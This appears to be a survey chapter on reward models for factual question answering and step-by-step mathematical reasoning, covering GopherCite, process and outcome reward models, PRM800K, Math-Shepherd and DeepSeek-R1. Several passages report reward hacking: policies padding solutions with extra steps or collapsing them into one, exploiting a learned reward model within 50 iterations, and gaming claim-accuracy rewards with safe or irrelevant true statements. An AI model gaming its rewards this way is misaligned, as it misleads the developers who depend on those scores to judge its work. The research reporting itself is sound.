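### GopherCite: one quotation and the option to decline

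Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, narrowed the rater's task further. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, gave a short answer and a single quotation from a web page. It sent the user's question to Google unchanged and read long stretches of the pages that came back. When the model wrote a quotation, the program allowed only text that appeared word for word in the source. Raters therefore knew the quotation was genuine and only had to judge whether it supported the answer.

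Raters judged whether each response was plausible and whether it was supported, then chose the better of two responses. A plausible answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply. A supported answer came with enough evidence to convince the rater, without further information, that the whole answer was true. An answer the rater knew to be false did not count as supported. The researchers kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' choices at least 85% of the time.

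The reward model had 7 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for the policy, and was trained on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it received only the question, the answer and the quotation. It learned to predict which response raters preferred and whether each response was both plausible and supported. The table gives the percentage of responses that raters judged both plausible and supported, for 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 questions from ELI5.

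| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both uses of the reward model helped substantially, and the best result on Natural Questions was close to the 83.5% for human-written answers with human-chosen evidence. As with WebGPT, adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 did not improve results on the short questions. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had made the samples too similar and had focused on ELI5, where it did help.

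Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, well below WebGPT's 69%. However, the tests differed, since Menick and colleagues used only Reddit answers that contained links, which tend to be better than average. Raters' choices also often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content. One rater said it was sometimes hard to decide which of two answers was more credible when they contained much the same information.

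GopherCite also used the reward model's score to decline questions, replying "I don't know" if even its best answer scored below a fixed threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. The reward model's score identified weak answers better than the probability the language model assigned to its answer.

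A single threshold works only if scores are comparable across questions, and training on comparisons alone doesn't guarantee that. Training the reward model to judge responses individually as well as in pairs may have made the scores more comparable.

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show that an answer can be supported by quoted evidence and still be false. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative, only slightly more than the 21.2% for the language model without any of this training. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and gave a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* as evidence.

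The raters' comments suggest they knew such claims were false. Their instructions mentioned truth, but Menick and colleagues explain that the training data had not covered such cases, so the researchers' checks of label quality never revealed this kind of error. The format also made a true answer harder to give, because hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow. Similarly, no single quotation can establish that no US president was ever an AI researcher, though this may be true.

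### Separate scores for separate faults

A long answer can contain both accurate and inaccurate sentences, and a single preference label doesn't show which sentence determined the annotator's choice. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the faults instead.

QA-Feedback is a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, each with passages that contain the information needed to answer it. It has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. A small language model, T5-large, was first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered the other questions, and annotators marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts; facts that were wrong or that the passages did not confirm; and missing information. For comparison, the same annotators gave ordinary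 preferences between pairs of answers. Marking faults and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

Each fault got its own reward model. The one for relevance gives +1 or −1 to every part of a sentence between commas or semicolons. The one for factuality does the same for every whole sentence. Completeness only makes sense for the answer as a whole, so the third reward model gives one score at the end, and it learned from pairs in the usual way. The reward for token $t$ combines them:

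$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta\, \ell_t$$

Here $R_k$ is reward model $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th segment that it scores. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each segment receives its reward as it ends. The last term, $\beta\, \ell_t$, is the usual per-token KL penalty. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

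Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, then adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so its reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, so it gets 0.8, plus 0.3 because the answer is complete. A preference reward model would give the whole answer a single score, such as −0.35, and PPO's value function would have to work out which sentence lowered it.

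The table compares four ways of training the policy. The first two columns give the percentage of segments in which the relevance and factuality reward models, respectively, detected no error, and the third gives the average completeness score.

| Training | No relevance error | No factual error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000 human answers | 51.3 | 74.9 | −0.05 |
| Supervised, all human answers | 50.8 | 75.6 | 0.04 |
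| Reinforcement learning, preference score | 48.2 | 78.1 | 0.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, three scores | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.14 |

These scores favour the last method because they come from the same three reward models that trained it. But annotators who checked 200 answers also found fewer factual errors and less missing information in its answers than in the others. Training on the ordinary preference score also reduced factual errors, but it made answers less relevant. When annotators judged overall quality, they preferred the three-score model in 61 cases (30.5%) and the preference-trained model in 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

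Narrow questions appear to give less noisy labels than broad ones. The preference model picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, barely above guessing. The completeness model was right on about 70.9% of its pairs, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Annotators also agreed with one another more on specific faults than on which answer was better.

Splitting the score means the developer must decide how much each part should count, and the parts conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words or tokens because the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly but ignored the passages and invented a great deal. Even lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of sentences without factual errors from 76% to 86%, because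 the model copied more from its sources.

### Factuality rewards for long answers

Later work has mostly replaced the human annotator with a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against a source. Researchers first built these programs, the best known of which is FActScore, to evaluate finished models. Using them as rewards proved harder. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on six sets of questions with long answers. It suggests that their developers may have concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and code and neglected factuality. A program can check a mathematical result against a known solution, but a long explanation has no single correct version to check it against.

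A reward based on the share of claims that are true is also easy to exploit. An answer that makes two safe claims, both true, scores 100%, while one that makes twenty claims, nineteen of them true, scores 95%, though most readers would learn more from the second. A developer can add a reward for detail, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that a policy can still raise its score with true statements that have little to do with the question. Existing checkers are also unsuitable for computing rewards in real time during training. The paper therefore introduces a new reward meant to address all of these problems.

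*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses different checks for short and long answers. A program verifies short answers directly. For long answers without a reference text, it compares the claims with search results. The training questions include some that have no answer, so that the policy can learn when not to answer. Also supervising the model's written reasoning did not significantly improve long answers.

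*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training starts, which avoids slow checks during training. It uses a reward model trained on human preferences only as an auxiliary reward, to keep answers readable, and it also penalizes excessive length. InstructGPT instead used one preference score to cover facts, style and length.

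By August 2026, researchers had turned to what answers leave out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) argues that checking claims measures only what an answer includes, not what it should have included. It proposes listing the information each answer should cover, based on the question and any reference document, and rewarding answers for how much of the list they cover. This resembles the completeness score of Wu and colleagues, but uses a written list for each question instead of a network trained on human comparisons.

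### Rewarding each search

Some questions need several searches. To answer where a film's director was born, for example, a system must first find the director's name and then look up the birthplace. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a known one. It can't show which search went wrong, and it also rewards a system that retrieved the wrong page but guessed correctly.

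*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses a process reward model, which judges and rewards each step of a solution. The model is generative, meaning that it writes out its reasons before giving a verdict of 1 or 0. It checks whether the step follows logically and whether the retrieved documents support it.

One 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on labels from an open language model, QwQ-32B, instead of human preferences. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each of 2,000 questions and kept 31,728 of the attempts. QwQ-32B labelled every step, and the smaller model learned to reproduce its reasons and verdicts. The researchers kept the steps that came after a mistake because a system that searches for the wrong thing can still recover with a better query. In an audit of 500 labels, agreement between QwQ-32B and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and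 1 is perfect, so the labels are useful but quite noisy.

To train the policy, the researchers built a tree of possible next steps for each question and gave each step $s$ the value

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + \alpha\, \hat{r}(s)$$

where $\hat{r}(s)$ is the reward model's verdict, $\alpha$ is its weight, and $\bar{Q}(s)$ averages the quality of what followed, including how well the final answers matched the known one. When two alternatives at the same point differed enough in value, they became a pair of preferred and rejected steps. The policy then learned from 15,877 such pairs with DPO. So the final answer still counts, but a lucky guess after a bad search is worth less than a sound route to the same result.

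The table gives averages over five question-answering benchmarks. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference. All the systems use language models with 7 billion parameters.

| System | What earns the reward | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Final answer | 32.0 | 40.7 |
| StepSearch | Steps, judged by the final result | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| PRO-Step without its reward model | Final answer, traced back to steps | 32.7 | 41.9 |
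| PRO-Step | Steps and final answer | 34.5 | 44.1 |

The reward model thus accounts for a modest 1.8 points of exact match. PRO-Step trailed StepSearch on MuSiQue, the hardest of the five datasets, with 12.5% against 13.8%. Its advantage was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. There it scored 44.1%, against 34.9% for Search-R1. PRO-Step also needed only 5,000 training questions, compared with about 170,000 training examples for Search-R1.

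Kim and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to check mathematics could do the same job. They sampled up to 128 attempts per question and used different reward models to pick the best. With the mathematics model, and with another trained on several subjects, the chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew, and were often worse than the most common answer. The researchers explain that these models check whether the reasoning is coherent but not whether the documents support it, so a larger pool contains more fluent but unsupported reasoning for them to pick. With PRO-Step's own reward model, the chosen answers scored about the same as the most common answer on two datasets and 4.9 F1 points higher on the third. Using its scores only to weight a vote among the attempts worked better still, with gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points on all three.

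## Reward models for multi-step reasoning

School mathematics problems usually have a single answer, unlike most of the requests for which InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses. Labels on worked solutions can therefore record correctness instead of preference, and a program can check final answers against stored ones at almost no expense. But a correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are correct, and judging those steps takes a competent reader or a substitute for one.

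Correctness labels can still train a pairwise reward model. If a language model writes eight solutions to a problem and three reach the right answer, pairing each right solution with each wrong one gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The right solution in each pair counts as preferred, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies as it does to a contractor's choices. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, built some of their training data similarly, pairing each correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem.

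Pairing discards some information, though, because a problem yields no pairs when all eight solutions fail or all eight succeed. The scores also still have an arbitrary zero point. Training directly on "right" and "wrong" labels avoids both problems, because it uses every solution and makes the score a probability of being correct.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution. Let $y$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $r$ be the model's score after a sigmoid has squeezed it between 0 and 1. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

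$$L_{\text{outcome}} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y) \log(1-r)\,\big]$$

If a solution is wrong, the loss is 2.30 when the model gives it a score of 0.9 and 0.11 when the score is 0.1.

A process reward model learns from a label $y_i$ for each of the $K$ steps and gives each step its own score $r_i$:

$$L_{\text{process}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i) \log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, use both losses. A step is typically one line of the solution.

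Step labels show where a failed solution goes wrong. With only outcome labels, the reward model has to infer from many failed solutions which steps tend to be wrong. On hard problems, nearly every sampled solution contains an error, so another "wrong" label adds very little information.

### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. Suppose a process reward model gives the four steps of a solution 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. The product of these scores is about 0.34, the minimum is 0.40 and the average is 0.81. The doubtful third step lowers the product and the minimum much more than the average.

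If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. But every step scored below 1 lowers the product. A solution with 40 steps, each scored 0.97, has a product of 0.30, so it ranks below the four-step solution even though none of its steps looks suspicious. If the scores are a little too low on routine steps, the rule penalises thorough solutions.

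The minimum doesn't depend on length, but it reflects only the worst step. A solution with four steps, each at 0.41, scores higher than the example above, which has a single step at 0.40, even though the product of the four step scores is only 0.03.

The choice between the product and the minimum seems to matter little in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) tried both rules when picking solutions to competition problems and got 78.2% right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Math-Shepherd used the minimum. A third option is to use only the last step's score, which makes sense only if the model has learned to judge all the steps so far. In the example, this would give 0.90 and miss the problem.

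### GSM8K and the first verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K data set and the outcome reward model, which they called a verifier. GSM8K contains about 8,500 word problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve in two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people.

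Freelancers wrote the problems and solutions, sometimes starting from suggestions by GPT-3. Other workers then solved each problem again, and the researchers fixed or discarded any problems where the answers differed. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems.

Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator, the model that writes solutions, on these human-written solutions. The verifier also needed incorrect solutions to learn from, so they had the generator write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and a program labelled each one as correct or incorrect based on its final answer. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest, an instance of best-of-n. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

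After every token, the verifier predicted whether the solution's final answer would be correct, so all tokens in a solution had the same target. This task was noisier and the verifier learned it more slowly, but it eventually did better than a verifier that scored only the finished solution, which soon overfitted. The researchers suspect that the extra predictions led the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers.

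Two results suggest that the verifier still judged solutions fairly crudely. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, which Cobbe and colleagues take as a sign that the verifier relied on coarse cues. Accuracy also rose only up to about 400 solutions per problem, then fell, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the few highest-scoring solutions improved accuracy, and with 100 solutions, using the top three to five worked best.

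### Right answers by wrong steps

Labels based only on final answers reward any solution that ends correctly, even if its reasoning is wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model trained on final answers alone, which they picked because it was especially bad. The problem was to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask two times whenever he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that there are two days in a day, and that the answer is therefore 12. Since 12 is correct, a program that checks only final answers would give this solution full marks.

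The DeepMind team measured how often this happens using the trace error rate, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems answered wrongly.

The researchers also collected step labels from people. Annotators saw a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or would have to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers treated every step before the mistake as correct and every step from the mistake onward as incorrect. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed the entry test, which required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the researchers had 1,560 annotated solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.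 Because this dataset was so small, they started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's weights.

The policies began from a 70-billion-parameter language model. The SFT model was trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions, while the few-shot model had only five worked examples in its prompt. Some policies then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 96 solutions to each problem, trains on a selection of them and repeats. The researchers selected either the solutions with the right final answer or the one that the outcome reward model scored highest. With the process reward model, they instead chose the best of 96 candidates for each successive step.

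At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions. The system took the most common answer, or let a reward model weight the votes.

| Starting point | Expert iteration on | Votes weighted by | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answers | Nothing | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| SFT | None | Nothing | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Few-shot | Final answers | Outcome model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
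| Few-shot | Outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| SFT | None | Outcome model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT | None | Process model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| SFT | Outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| SFT | Process model | Process model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The kind of supervision made little difference to final-answer accuracy. The few-shot model trained on final answers had an error rate of 23.5%, against 22.3% for the SFT model, although its training needed only the answer to each problem and not a written solution. Its reasoning was much worse, with a trace error of 19.8% against 11.4%.

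The comparison between the two few-shot policies that used the outcome reward model to weight votes is more surprising. The policy trained directly on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, while the one trained on the outcome model's scores had a trace error of 5.5%, even though the outcome model was itself trained only on final answers.

Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-trained reward model's predictions for each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suggest that the model learns to recognise sound steps because this is easier than working out the answer and checking it. Part of the gap arises because, when a solution goes wrong at step five, the outcome label also marks step one as "incorrect", which no reader could predict from step one alone. But the pattern also held for last steps alone, where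 no later mistake can affect the label.

The trace error rates are not very reliable. Two annotators judged each of about 200 solutions per model, and the table averages their verdicts. Counting only errors that both annotators marked changes the 12.4% to 2.1% and the 5.5% to 2.6%, which reverses the order. Counting errors that either annotator marked gives 22.8% and 8.4%. The large gap therefore depends on errors that only one annotator marked, and it may consist mostly of muddled steps like Tyrion's, which some readers judge more strictly than others, or of noise. The comparison between the few-shot and SFT policies without a reward model is more reliable, since the same policy has the lower error rate under both counts.

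As with GopherCite, the system can also decline to answer when the reward model's score is low. The SFT model with the process reward model answered 14.1% of problems wrongly. When it skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell to 2.7%.

Uesato and colleagues warn against applying these results to other fields. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also roughly rewards correct steps. When the outcome is a user's satisfaction, a manipulative step may improve it.

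### MATH and PRM800K

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a set of 12,500 high school competition problems, much harder than the short problems in GSM8K. *CITER* (2025) lists the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME among the competitions. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each has a full worked solution, and a program can grade the final answer by converting it to a standard form and checking for an exact match.

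Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used MATH to collect step labels on a far larger scale. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Human labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method. For most of the project, they stopped labeling a solution at its first negative step. To join this main phase, a labeler had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

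Because labellers' time was scarce, the researchers preferred to show them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the model has missed, so its labels are likely to be useful for training. This is a form of active learning, in which the model's weaknesses determine which data people label next. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, though 73% of the individual steps are correct.

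The study used reward models only to select solutions, not to train the generator. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and the reward model selected one per problem. The process reward model's selections were correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote and well below the process model, whose lead widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, accuracy was 72.9% with the process model, 63.8% with the outcome model and 61.3% with majority voting.

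This comparison isn't quite fair in either direction. The outcome model trained on ten times as many solutions, but the process model's were better chosen. Final-answer labels also contain false positives like Tyrion's masks. To separate these effects, the researchers let the large process reward model stand in for the human labelers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

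- step labels from the large model, up to the first mistake
- one label per solution from the large model, "right" only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's whole-solution labels came second and final-answer checking last. So false positives explain part of the outcome model's weakness, but knowing where the mistake is also helps. In the same set-up, active learning made labelling an estimated 2.6 times as efficient. Retraining the selecting model during the process should have helped further, but it was unstable and the researchers couldn't find out why.

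The process reward model also misses some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same colours. The generator counted five favourable cases out of 30, one per colour, and the reward model accepted this plausible argument. The generator had overlooked that Bob has two balls of the colour he needs to return, so the correct probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

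### Why the two studies disagree

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that step labels barely improved final answers, but Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a large improvement. The OpenAI team attributed the difference mainly to the amount of step supervision, since they had 75,000 annotated solutions and DeepMind had 1,560. In OpenAI's small-scale experiments, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, which matches DeepMind's result, but step labels worked better than outcome labels as their number grew.

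The problems also differ. When a solution has only a few arithmetic steps, an outcome model can probably learn which steps are wrong without step labels, and DeepMind's agreement figures suggest that its model did. This is harder with the longer solutions in MATH. A stronger base model is the least convincing explanation, since OpenAI's small models also benefited from step labels.

Math-Shepherd supports the view that problem difficulty affects how much process reward models help, because it used the same method on GSM8K and MATH. When a 70-billion-parameter model generated 256 solutions per problem, switching from an outcome to a process reward model raised accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2% on GSM8K and from 40.4% to 44.5% on MATH.

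### Step labels from automatic rollouts

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human judgements. Math-Shepherd replaces them with an automatic test that needs only each problem's correct final answer. To label a step, a language model completes the solution from that step eight times, producing eight "rollouts". The "hard" rule labels the step good if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, while the "soft" rule uses the share of rollouts that do. The Math-Shepherd team labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way and trained its reward model on the hard labels.

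Such a label measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the model still reaches the right answer one time in ten after a certain wrong step. The step then gets a good label under the hard rule 34% of the time with four rollouts and 57% of the time with eight. Extra rollouts make the label less accurate here, and Math-Shepherd reports that the accuracy of hard labels fell as rollouts increased beyond four. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the model can complete the solution from a correct step only one time in ten, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time and the step gets a bad label.

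The researchers labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand, and the hard labels were 86% accurate on these steps. That figure is for labels from a 70-billion-parameter model with four rollouts, but the training data came from a 7-billion-parameter model with eight rollouts.

| Labels | Solutions | Who or what judged them | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 100 for each of 7,500 GSM8K problems | A program | Whether the final answer is right |
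| Uesato and colleagues | 1,560 to GSM8K problems | People with a reference solution | Whether the steps so far are right |
| PRM800K | 75,000 to MATH problems | People with the final answer | Whether each step is right, usually up to the first mistake |
| Math-Shepherd | About 440,000 to GSM8K and MATH problems | Eight rollouts per step | Whether the right answer is still within reach |

The labels were useful in reinforcement learning even though they are noisy. Math-Shepherd trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral with PPO and gave a reward after every step instead of one at the end.

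| Reward for Mistral-7B | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Process reward model | 84.1 | 33.0 |

After the policy improved, the same reward model was no longer much use for selecting the policy's solutions. On MATH, the solutions it selected were correct 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote. In other tests, using a small reward model to score a larger generator's solutions also hurt results.

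On MATH, a reward model trained on the automatic labels was better at selecting solutions than one trained on PRM800K. This doesn't show that rollouts produce better labels than people do, because the data sets differed in other ways. The solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4, while Math-Shepherd scored solutions by open models and used a data set four times larger.

A problem from a Hungarian school exam shows how scoring each step can help catch an error. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. One solution incorrectly added six 18s to get 90, and everything after that was wrong. An outcome reward model scored this solution 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave a solution with the right answer. The process reward model gave the faulty sum 0.53 and later steps 0.38.

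Rollouts are expensive. With ten steps and eight rollouts per step, each solution needs 80 more. By the estimate of Yuan and colleagues, collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. They showed that one can get step scores without any step labels by giving the outcome model a different form. Its score is the implied reward familiar from DPO, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio between the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model. Because a solution's probability is a product over its steps, this score splits into one part for each step $s_t$ of the solution to problem $x$:

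$$r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})\big]$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, suppose the log ratios of three steps are 4, 2 and −10. The steps then score 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5, and the solution scores their sum, −0.2. Training adjusts only the total, but to get the total right across many solutions, the model has to divide it among the steps, and the resulting step scores tend to be useful. In tests on MATH with three generators, this method selected better solutions than the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve the results further. The method works with pairs of right and wrong solutions and also with unpaired labels, and training on unpaired labels was more data-efficient.

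### Step labels without known answers

All these methods need a known answer to each problem. More recent work drops this requirement, and much of it tests reward models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions by 12 language models. Human experts marked the first incorrect step in each solution, if there was one. A reward model has to find that step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero.

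In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) labelled solution steps without an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. A 14-billion-parameter process reward model trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when trained on labels from a single check.

It also did slightly better than a model whose labels came from a checker that could see the right answer (66.4). According to the researchers, that checker relied on the answer, passing flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in those that didn't. On 788 steps that the researchers labeled, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, and a single check did so 76% of the time. However, a vote can't remove errors that the checker makes every time, and the 1.1-point margin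 over the answer-based labels is small.

Rahman and colleagues then used their reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. With the best reward model, which writes out its reasons before judging each step, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a reward based on known answers. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so one question changes the score on them by more than three points. The version without written reasons found errors more accurately on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7) but produced a weaker policy (44.1%). Razin and colleagues likewise found that a more accurate preference model does not always train a better policy.

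Those results used only the reward model's final judgment of each solution. Rewarding the steps directly gave policies new ways to raise their reward without reasoning better. One formula based 40% of the reward on the share of steps judged correct. Under this formula, a failed solution with three of its four steps judged correct earns 0.30 for its steps. If the policy splits the easy arithmetic into more steps, so that 18 of 19 are judged correct, the same failed solution earns 0.38. Policies did learn to pad their solutions this way. Another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, and policies learned to put the whole solution into one step.

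Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither written verdicts nor answers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to that sign. If the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third, the hypothesis that the first error is in step three scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, while the hypothesis that there is no error scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.22. The researchers score several solutions together in one long text because language models judge more reliably when they can compare solutions. They then train a process reward model to pick the highest-scoring hypotheses.

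On all four groups of problems in ProcessBench, the trained model scored higher than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Its F1 score was 58.3, compared with 49.8, on GSM8K problems and 39.8, compared with 26.6, on the hardest problems, which come from mathematical olympiads. Its average of about 48 is far below ScalePRM's 67.5.

The unsupervised reward model looked much better as a selector. When a mathematics model wrote eight solutions per problem, the unsupervised reward model picked a correct one 60.1% of the time, and nine supervised models did so between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. But models trained so differently all scored within a percentage point of each other, so the test may not distinguish good reward models from mediocre ones.

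Gadetsky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compare their unsupervised reward model with a supervised one of the same design. Both were trained on the same PRM800K solutions, but only the supervised model used the human labels. When the supervised model was the only source of reward, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy learned to exploit it in fewer than 50 iterations. The unsupervised model did not fail during the run, and the policy trained with it ended up slightly better than one trained on known answers. With a more general policy of the same size, both reward models eventually failed. The researchers don't yet know why the unsupervised model lasted longer.

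## Rewards for reasoning models today: automatic checks, preference scores and written assessments

Experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues showed that a learned reward model can fail quickly once a policy trains against it. A program that compares the final answer with a stored one gives a policy much less to exploit, because its rules are fixed and a developer can read and correct them. Developers of reasoning models therefore moved much of their reinforcement learning to verifiable rewards, at least for questions whose answers a program can check.

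*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage by now. In one experiment, the researchers trained an open NVIDIA model on software tasks from the data company Surge AI, with no demonstrations and no KL penalty. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of programming work, rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. Experts build such datasets from tasks that can be graded, whereas InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers.

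### DeepSeek-R1 and its rules

DeepSeek documented this change in unusual detail for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It had no demonstrations and no preference labels. Its reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

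$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the reference answer. For code, a compiler ran the model's program on a set of test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer, but neither this reward nor the checks on answers and code assessed the reasoning itself.

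The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compared them with one another. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, so DeepSeek's programs graded about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT's reward model scored. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%.

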